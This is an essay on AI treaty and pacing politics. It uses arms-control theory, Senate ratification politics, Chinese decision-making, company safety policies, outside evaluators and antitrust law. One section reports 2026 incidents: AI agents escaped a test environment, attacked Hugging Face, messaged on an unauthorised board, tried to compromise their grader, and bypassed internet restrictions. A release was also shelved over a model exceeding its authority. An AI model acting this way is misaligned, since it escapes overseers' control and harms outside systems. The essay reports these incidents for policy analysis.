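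Unlike nuclear weapons, the leading AI systems belong to private companies. The American government owned every bomb and bomb factory in 1946, and Nixon could limit missile defences because the armed forces answered to him. A president who signed an AI treaty would have to impose it on companies that could lobby, sue or move some of their work abroad. Ferguson, a historian, describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He argues that a détente between Washington and Beijing would also calm the companies. A détente might remove their best excuse for hurrying, but OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry.

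In all four episodes the danger came mainly from the other side's weapons and from the war that might follow. A leader in AI also has to fear its own systems, and no nuclear power had that reason to stop. The nearest equivalent is Eisenhower's doubt that victory would leave anything but a wasteland.

That reason matters only if leaders believe the danger is real. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do before Baruch made his proposal. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy reportedly put the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war at one in three or higher. According to Finke, such fears persuaded governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. He assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as frightened. Several heads of AI companies have said they are, but the presidents who would have to sign an agreement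 have not lived through anything comparable.

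## How does domestic politics decide what a government can accept?

An American president who wanted an AI treaty would have to negotiate with both Beijing and the Senate, and either could reject it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which each government bargains with other governments and also with the people at home who can block the result, such as legislators, generals, party elders or voters.

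Suppose a treaty would divide the world's permitted training compute between the United States and China, and China would accept an American share of up to 65 per cent. The president would settle for 50 per cent, but the senators he needs want at least 55. Both countries could then accept any American share from 55 to 65 per cent. If the senators wanted 60, fewer deals would be possible, but those left would be better for the United States, and the president could truthfully tell China that the Senate would reject anything lower. (Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling.) If the senators wanted 70, there would be no deal, even though the president and China could have agreed on one.

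### Why can a hawk sign what a dove can't?

Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he visited China in 1972. Since then people have said that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that hawks, who usually favour confrontation, can make peace more easily than doves, who usually favour compromise. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), think a dove could have gone too, but would have had to concede more to win support at home.

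Their model starts from what politicians want. A country spends a share m of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share n. A politician values the outcome at

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's strength relative to its rival. A hawk cares more about relative strength, so he has a higher g.

In an invented example, both countries spend 20 per cent of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty requires each to cut this to 10 per cent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 20 per cent.

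| | No treaty | Both keep the treaty | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1.2) | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Dove (g = 0.5) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

A hawkish president and a dovish one both gain from an arms treaty if the rival keeps it. If the rival cheats, the hawk is worse off than with no treaty, while the dove is still slightly better off because he wanted to spend less on weapons anyway. Most senators know less than the president about the rival's weapons and how to check them. If a hawk signs, they can infer that he has good reason to trust the rival. They can't infer this when a dove signs, because he would sign whether or not he had such a reason.

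This advantage has a limit. A president who is hawkish enough won't offer even the smallest concession the rival would accept, so the two sides never sign an agreement.

A dovish president can get help from a senator who specialises in defence and knows as much as the president does. Such senators tend to be hawkish, and they can demand concessions in return for an endorsement. Suppose one of them has the hawk's values and, as a member of the other party, also gains 0.15 from denying the president a victory. The president can win him over with a concession worth 0.05 if the rival will comply, but needs one worth 0.25 if the rival will cheat. The other senators can see how much the president conceded, so an endorsement won with a small concession reassures them even though the president bargained for it. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession the ratification premium.

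They compare two pairs of agreements with Moscow:

| Agreement | President | What he offered the hawks | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Weapons programmes that his government wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A larger rise in defence spending than he had planned | Withdrawn |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Very little | 95–0 |
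| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | 71–26 |

Carter came closer to winning Senate approval for the SALT II treaty than the result suggests. He had cancelled the B-1 bomber and talked of eliminating nuclear weapons, so he needed someone to vouch for him. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator known for his expertise on defence, wanted military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent, and in December 1979 he announced about 4. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book about the debate, concluded that the Senate would have approved it if the vote had been held in August. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly stop an AI treaty weeks before a vote.

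The other pair fits less well with the idea that good verification wins over sceptics. Bush's Moscow Treaty relied on inspections left over from an older agreement, and Senator John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. Obama's treaty had similar limits and newly negotiated inspections, but it got 24 fewer votes in the Senate. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's national security staff, said that Bush could have told senators to trust him, but that they didn't trust Obama to have made the best deal he could.

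The comparison is imperfect, though. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators new reason for doubt, and Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections shortly before the vote on New START. Kreps and colleagues also admit that they can't easily distinguish a hawk from a senator who just wants the other party's president to fail.

Their full list of 15 arms agreements with Moscow since 1945 weakly supports the same conclusion. The Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. If the two failures had been distributed at random, both would have been Democratic agreements about one time in seven. Senators' votes show a clearer difference between the parties. At least 96 per cent of the Democratic senators who voted on each Republican-signed agreement supported it. Only 7 per cent of Republicans supported the Democratic-signed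 nuclear test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999, and 32 per cent supported New START, which a Democrat also signed.

### Do voters punish restraint?

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the hawk's advantage on the public in a series of survey experiments. For one of them, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens in April and May 2017.

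The respondents read about an imaginary President Richards, who faced a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. Whether he was a hawk or a dove varied at random, as did his party. In half of the versions he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing. Respondents then said whether they "approve of how President Richards is doing his job".

The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but respondents still penalized the dove.

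Because Richards got nothing from China in return, the experiment is better evidence about a unilateral slowdown in AI than about a treaty in which both countries stop and inspectors check. On mutual limits, Kreps and colleagues cite a December 2010 Pew survey in which a majority of Americans supported New START. But 52 per cent of respondents had heard only a little about the treaty and 31 per cent had heard nothing, so the senators who opposed it had little to fear from voters.

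Neither survey asked about AI. Any poll on slowing AI needs the same distinction, because people who say development should slow down may be thinking of American companies, every country, or no one in particular. They might favour a verified treaty but be furious with a president who paused alone. Even a poll that specified a verified treaty would measure opinion before anyone had campaigned against the treaty.

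The terms may matter to voters as much as who proposes them. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager ran a survey experiment on presidential approval and found that the public in some conflicts judges a deal by whether it looks fair. A leader who wants approval then prefers an equal split, and will take risks to avoid accepting less. Senators also looked for equality in 1972. Critics of SALT I disliked that it allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, even though America's were better. Nixon won over the leading hawk, Henry Jackson, partly by backing his demand for equal numbers in the next treaty.

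An equal cap on training compute is the easiest to explain to voters, but it would also eliminate much of the United States' lead in AI. The two governments might do better with equal headline numbers and less visible concessions elsewhere.

### Does a settlement need new leaders?

Elizabeth Stanley, whose book Slantchev reviewed, thinks long wars tend to end when the governing coalition changes. Most wars last less than six months, and governments may need that long to learn who is stronger. It is harder to explain why some governments keep fighting through years of stalemate.

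Stanley describes three obstacles to ending a war, and each has a likely counterpart in an AI race. Some leaders benefit from the war and don't want it to end, just as some politicians and companies benefit from the race. Others learn too little, because advisers give them poor information or they watch the wrong indicators. Others want to stop but can't, because allies or opponents at home have trapped them. Truman trapped himself with his promise about the prisoners in Korea, and a president who has promised never to hold back AI might have the same trouble.

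A new governing coalition can remove an obstacle to peace because it doesn't have to defend the old policy. Stanley expects peace to become more likely when one side becomes moderately more hawkish and the other more dovish. During the Korean War, the more hawkish Eisenhower replaced Truman, while Stalin's death brought more moderate leaders to power in Moscow. She also tested her theory on 20 wars fought since the Second World War.

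Slantchev likes this line of research but doubts that Stanley has found the cause. Stalin's death was unrelated to the Korean War, but many governments change because of the war they are fighting. Churchill came to power in May 1940 because events had discredited his predecessor's policy. If people replace a government because they want peace, then the war ended because of whatever made them want peace, and the new government was only the means. Eisenhower may also have been able to threaten escalation because Truman's unpopular rearmament had by then produced the necessary forces.

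The same doubt would apply if a new American president signed an AI treaty in 2029. The change of president might have led to the treaty, or a frightening accident might have led to both. A forecaster may only need to know that new leaders and treaties tend to arrive together, but the cause matters to anyone trying to bring about a treaty, because replacing a leader won't help if the people who choose the next one haven't changed their minds.

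Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, explains why a hawk leading a democracy and a dove leading a dictatorship might make a good pair. The hawk can persuade voters that peace is safe. The dove doesn't need to persuade voters, so he can act on his preferences and will pursue a deal more eagerly. Goldfien finds this pattern in the peace between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and in the one between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Gorbachev knew that Reagan could sell a deal at home, and Reagan found Gorbachev's eagerness attractive, so each had reason to negotiate with the other. Two cases that both ended in peace can show how the pairing works, but not how often it succeeds.

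### What could pass in Washington?

A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. Neither party is close to holding 67 seats. An AI treaty would therefore need votes from many senators who fear losing to China, as well as from those who fear AI.

The two sides of the American debate over AI regulation are far apart. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027. That month Trump told an international summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said the technology had some bad elements and people had to watch it.

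In the terms used by Kreps and colleagues, someone who wants to stop AI whatever China does is a dove. Fear of AI makes such a politician more willing to sign a limit but less able to persuade others that China will keep it. A senator with a long record of hostility to Beijing would be much more persuasive about that. On the danger from AI itself, the most persuasive people are those who profit from it. Ansari was reposting an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against handing society over to AI. According to VOA, Wang asked researchers to leave the "default path", which is a much weaker request than asking Congress for a ban.

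Trump might have a hawk's advantage in selling an AI limit at home, because his hostility to regulation would make his signature quite convincing evidence that he thought the limit necessary. Mattes and Weeks expected his tough reputation to help him sell talks with North Korea in 2018, although Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argued at the time that he couldn't count on it. His record as a hawk on China is more mixed. His government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China but licensed some of them, including Nvidia's H200, and hawks have criticised it for expecting too much from Beijing.

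Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January they will choose the hearings. In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, held one called "Winning the AI Race". We can't infer from the election what voters want on AI, since they had a war and much else to consider. Nixon also faced a Democratic Senate, but its doves didn't want to defeat a limit just because a Republican had negotiated it. Today's Democrats might be more willing to do that. Kreps and colleagues expect smaller cuts and higher premiums when the parties are further apart, although they expect this to hurt Democratic presidents most.

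A president could try to avoid the two-thirds Senate vote. Nixon submitted the 1972 freeze on missile launchers to both chambers as an executive agreement, which needs only ordinary majorities. But an AI limit would have to bind private companies, which would probably take a new law, and most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. An agreement made without a two-thirds Senate vote would also be easier for the next president to abandon, although Senate approval didn't stop Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty.

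The comparison with arms control looks weakest on lobbying. Kreps and colleagues say that few interest groups take part in debates over nuclear treaties, and that most of those that do are ideological. Trade agreements, by contrast, create winners and losers who lobby Congress and give it their own information. A president then has to satisfy more people and has less of an information advantage over them.

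As with trade, a training cap would cost identifiable companies a lot of money. Those companies also know more about their systems than the president does, so if a hawkish president said a limit was safe, an AI company could send its own engineers to tell the Senate otherwise. Companies and investors can also spend money to defeat legislators who support a limit, whereas the people it would protect are spread across the country and hard to organise.

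Concessions made to win endorsements could also weaken the treaty. Hawks in the Senate might ask for more military AI, tighter controls on chip exports or new data centres. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised to spend more on weapons their treaties didn't cover. Beijing would have more reason to object to new American data centres, because they could shorten the time it had to respond if the United States broke the agreement. It might be safer to offer funding for cyberdefence, or for American inspectors and the intelligence agencies that would watch China.

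### Who would have to agree in Beijing?

Xi Jinping faces no election and no independent legislature, so he could presumably accept a limit without first proving to the public that he is a hawk. Goldfien's theory suggests that he would keep this freedom even if he had to satisfy other senior party members. They usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge whether a deal is safe without relying on a leader's reputation. They could still reject a deal if they disliked its terms.

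A leader who is free to make a deal may not want one. Gorbachev had both the freedom and the desire, but the theory doesn't imply that Xi has both. Xi's control over the party might let him accept a limit quickly, or it might let him keep racing after most of his colleagues had begun to worry.

Autocrats can also have domestic reasons to prolong a contest. In Slantchev's alternative account of the Korean War, Mao could use the fighting to consolidate his power and push through painful policies. Peace would have been a propaganda disaster, because some Chinese prisoners didn't want to come home. A Chinese leader who had asked the country to make sacrifices for technological independence might find it similarly awkward to accept American inspectors.

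Economic officials in Beijing would have reason to dislike a cap on AI, and security officials would have reason to fear AI that the party couldn't direct. But the Chinese government has sometimes pursued growth and control with the same policy. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in 2022 that the government used its campaign against the big internet companies to push them towards core technologies, including AI. Strict domestic regulation therefore isn't good evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on its most advanced systems.

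There is much less evidence about internal politics in Beijing than in Washington. The United States publishes roll-call votes, and researchers can read Carter's memos about which senators to approach. China has no comparable public record of its leaders' current arguments over AI. Chinese officials and scholars also speak under political constraints, so their public support for cooperation may reflect the party's position more than their own judgment. A forecast that depends on a faction in Beijing winning an argument deserves very little confidence.

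### Does talk of a race make a deal harder?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that talk of an AI race influences politics through the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it limits what governments will regulate at home and reduces international agreements to toothless declarations. In his account, both the United States and China reason this way, and each cites the other's haste to justify its own.

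OpenAI warned the American government in 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May of that year, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters said that America might otherwise lose to China.

These examples show that opponents of regulation talk about a race, but not that this talk changed what anyone would accept. Abiri himself says the idea survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want simple stories. If so, their interests may explain their positions more than the idea does. The ten-year ban on state rules also failed to become law, so talk of a race wasn't enough to win even a domestic fight over regulation.

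Gottfried and Trager provide better evidence of cause and effect. In their experiment, aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader made compromise less valuable to a president and raised the approval he could expect from going to war. So hostile statements from Beijing could make it harder for an American president to win support for a limit. But the experiment tested only a foreign leader's rhetoric, in crises over disputed goods. It didn't test whether voters reject an AI treaty after their own politicians have spent years telling them they're in a race.

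Research on hawks suggests that the effect of talking about an AI race depends on who is speaking. Such talk makes a cautious politician look naive and gives opponents an easy line of attack. But it can help a leader who has used it himself, because voters will assume he wouldn't stop racing unless stopping was wise. It may hurt him abroad, however. Goldfien cites two studies arguing that foreign governments and publics find doves attractive partners because their commitment to diplomacy is sincere. Chinese leaders might reasonably wonder whether a president who had promised to win had really changed his mind.

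Hawks reply that the language is accurate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that China likes the idea of AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent.

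Their claim about Beijing's intentions rests mainly on its conduct in trade and on other countries' violations of older treaties. One of those examples supports a different lesson because, as they say themselves, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Better inspectors wouldn't have solved that problem, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way if Washington caught China cheating and then decided that a confrontation would be too damaging.

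Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, trained models, talent and electricity can't be inspected or capped. By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and they edited it. The argument is in tension with their own policy, which requires the United States to track chips around the world. They admit that smugglers and cloud services get past today's controls. If better enforcement could close those gaps, some of the same methods could help verify a treaty.

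The objection that the two legal systems differ is harder to answer, because it would matter even if Beijing had not decided whether to cheat. An American company that broke the limit would have to worry about whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits, while a Chinese laboratory acting on the party's orders would have much less to fear. A hawkish senator could therefore demand more intrusive inspections in China than in the United States. Beijing would probably refuse unless the inspections were equal, and the senator would then have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres to get the access he wanted in China.

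## What limits have AI companies accepted?

No AI company has yet had to comply with a treaty, but several have said when they would slow down or stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work.

### When would OpenAI step aside for a rival?

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for safety. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

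OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it applies only when that rival is about to win the race to AGI. It does not restrict OpenAI while OpenAI is ahead, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The company has never announced that anyone met the conditions, so the promise is untested. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's executives would first have to tell their investors that their main competitor was about to win and was careful enough to be helped.

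OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* used the Charter's promise to step aside to reassure people about the company's incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company and leaves the promise out. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a joint pause, but he doesn't specify what would trigger one. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

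Euronews also quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. But selling access to a model doesn't enable customers to train the next one, so the company that trains it could still gain a lead.

### How does Anthropic's lead enter its rule?

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no such pledge.

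Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet, so it dropped the pledge before being forced to fall behind.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old rule, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A treaty that set its limits by capability would give every signatory the same incentive.

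Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes delay depend on the company's position relative to its competitors. The rule covers "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress and looks likely to speed it up further.

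If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. But this duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The appendix containing this rule doesn't specify how long a lead must be to count as significant. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, counts any lead over three months as significant, and needs a year to make its safety argument. It would have had to wait the full year under the old rule, but under the new one it can continue without the argument after six months, when its lead has shrunk to three. If it had started only two months ahead, the new rule wouldn't have required any delay.

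This closely resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits until safety research or the follower catches up. Anthropic also commits to matching its competitors' precautions, and delaying until it does, if every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not a delay.

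OpenAI's Charter requires it to stop competing when a trustworthy rival is about to win, and Anthropic's policy requires a delay when Anthropic is safely ahead or all its rivals are careful. Neither requirement applies in a close race with a rival that is careless or that the company doesn't trust. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its executives.

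Secrecy weakens the rule further. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its lead or strong evidence about its rivals' precautions. An outside body that could confirm either the lead or the precautions would therefore make the promise less vague and more demanding.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that if the promise had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written it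 that way. Employees and policymakers who relied on the old wording have a fair complaint, but the new wording is probably a better guide to what the company would do.

### What stopped in the summer of 2026?

In July OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. About 95 per cent of the agents ran an unreleased research model. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the agents escaped the closed environment they were supposed to work in. Hundreds attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Holland & Knight calls it the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during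 a structured test.

OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said the pause covered training meant for deployment and lasted two weeks, but its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released a new model the day after publishing that post.

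OpenAI's second pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date, but said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authority.

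Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated July's Hugging Face attack, but it is harder to confirm that nobody trained a model in August. Neither company had outside evaluators embedded in its offices yet. Satellites would not have helped much either, since data centres can keep serving customers while training stops.

These pauses show that a leading company will stop some work without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks. A pause that short is unlikely to decide who wins the race. A treaty would require far more. The companies also resumed training in August without any sign that their rivals had slowed down.

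### What did Amodei propose, and who followed?

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. Employees wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, made many more people aware of the issue. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

He gave two reasons for acting now. AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what poorly controlled agents could do. Within six to 12 months, he warned, more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his three steps:

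1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei compared the first step to banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest firms. The second step could require a model that reached a certain level of capability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, to pass agreed tests before its developer went further. It could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. His condition was that China must not overtake the United States, and he supported tighter chip controls to prevent that.

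Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would not limit the most dangerous work inside the laboratory. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a variation of the proposal.

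Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry had no need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that can fix its own product by waiting doesn't need its rivals to wait too, but this argument fails if the danger comes from somebody else's product, which is what worried Amodei.

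On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised to maintain internal controls and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Meta and Anthropic could both sign it because it included outside scrutiny but not a slower pace of development.

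### How much can the evaluators see?

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (mid-October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff can see almost everything that the company's own risk assessors see, except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask for deletions only within narrow categories defined beforehand. This arrangement is a small version of the neutral third party that Coe and Vaynman suggested for arms control.

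OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would each study a particular question. Apollo, for instance, would look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce's first assignment lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

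Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thinks this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

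The list matters more because of a dispute in October. OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell outside evaluators anything awkward.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a real and voluntary step by OpenAI, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September. A government accord with modest terms can apparently give a company a lower standard to meet.

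METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was still doing the research. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that progress might accelerate further.

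A doubled pace is close to the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is two years' worth of progress in one year. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by nine each year, a doubled pace multiplies it by 81. The policy compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. METR compared the pace with the previous year's, so its result doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company would publish its own analysis. He also said Anthropic had "redacted a lot" of METR's report, partly because the details could help rivals go faster.

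That report is the best evidence so far for the value of outside access, even though it came from a separate project that began before Amodei's pledge. It also shows a gap in the first step, which is that no company has agreed to a speed limit that an evaluator could check. METR could therefore establish that Anthropic was speeding up, but not that it had broken any rule.

### Would it be legal for companies to slow down together?

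A speed limit is part of Amodei's second step, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

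Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement to slow down if a court saw it as merely a restriction on output. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies would face much less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but that wouldn't be an agreement to slow down.

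Older federal antitrust guidelines gave some collaborations a safe harbour, and two think tanks, ITIF and ICLE, want the government to restore it. Collaborations were generally safe if the participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that joint research was presumed lawful if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work. ICLE would raise the market-share threshold for research to 25 per cent, and wants safety standards that are open to everyone to be judged under the rule of reason.

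These changes would help with standards but do little for a pacing agreement. A useful pacing agreement has to include nearly all the leading developers, so it would exceed any safe harbour's share limit and might not leave three capable groups outside it.

Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government mediation or a waiver. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would protect the companies only partly, because customers and competitors can also sue. Congress could pass an exemption. It could also impose the limit itself, and the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Amodei prefers regulation because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

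Anthropic's conditional rule suggests that a company can instead announce what it will do if others take similar precautions, and let them respond. American law doesn't generally forbid competitors to act alike when each decides for itself. But a court may infer an agreement if the companies signal to one another carefully enough. Without direct talks, they would also find it hard to settle exactly what the others had to do. Competition law therefore restricts the conversations that could assure each company that its rivals would comply.

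Competition law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, admitting evaluators or supporting a law that binds everyone. Executives who cite it as a reason to do none of these are using it as an excuse.

### What predicted restraint?

The table sorts the companies' main commitments and actions by what each depended on. The entries on cost are judgments.

| Limit | Kind | Followed a recent incident? | Cost to the company |
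|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to step aside, 2018 | Conditional on a trusted rival being about to win | No | None so far |
| Anthropic's original pause rule, 2023 | Unilateral | No | Possibly very high, and dropped in 2026 |
| Anthropic's current delay rule, 2026 | Conditional on its lead or rivals' precautions | No | No delay announced |
| The August pauses | Unilateral | Yes | Weeks of some training and testing |
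| OpenAI's September pause and shelved model | Unilateral | Yes | A planned flagship release |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Unilateral | Yes | Some secrecy and embarrassment |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Unilateral, after a rival's pledge | Yes | Less, because access is narrower |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary, jointly with the government | Yes | Low |

No law required any of these limits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't limit how capable their models can be. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate documents.

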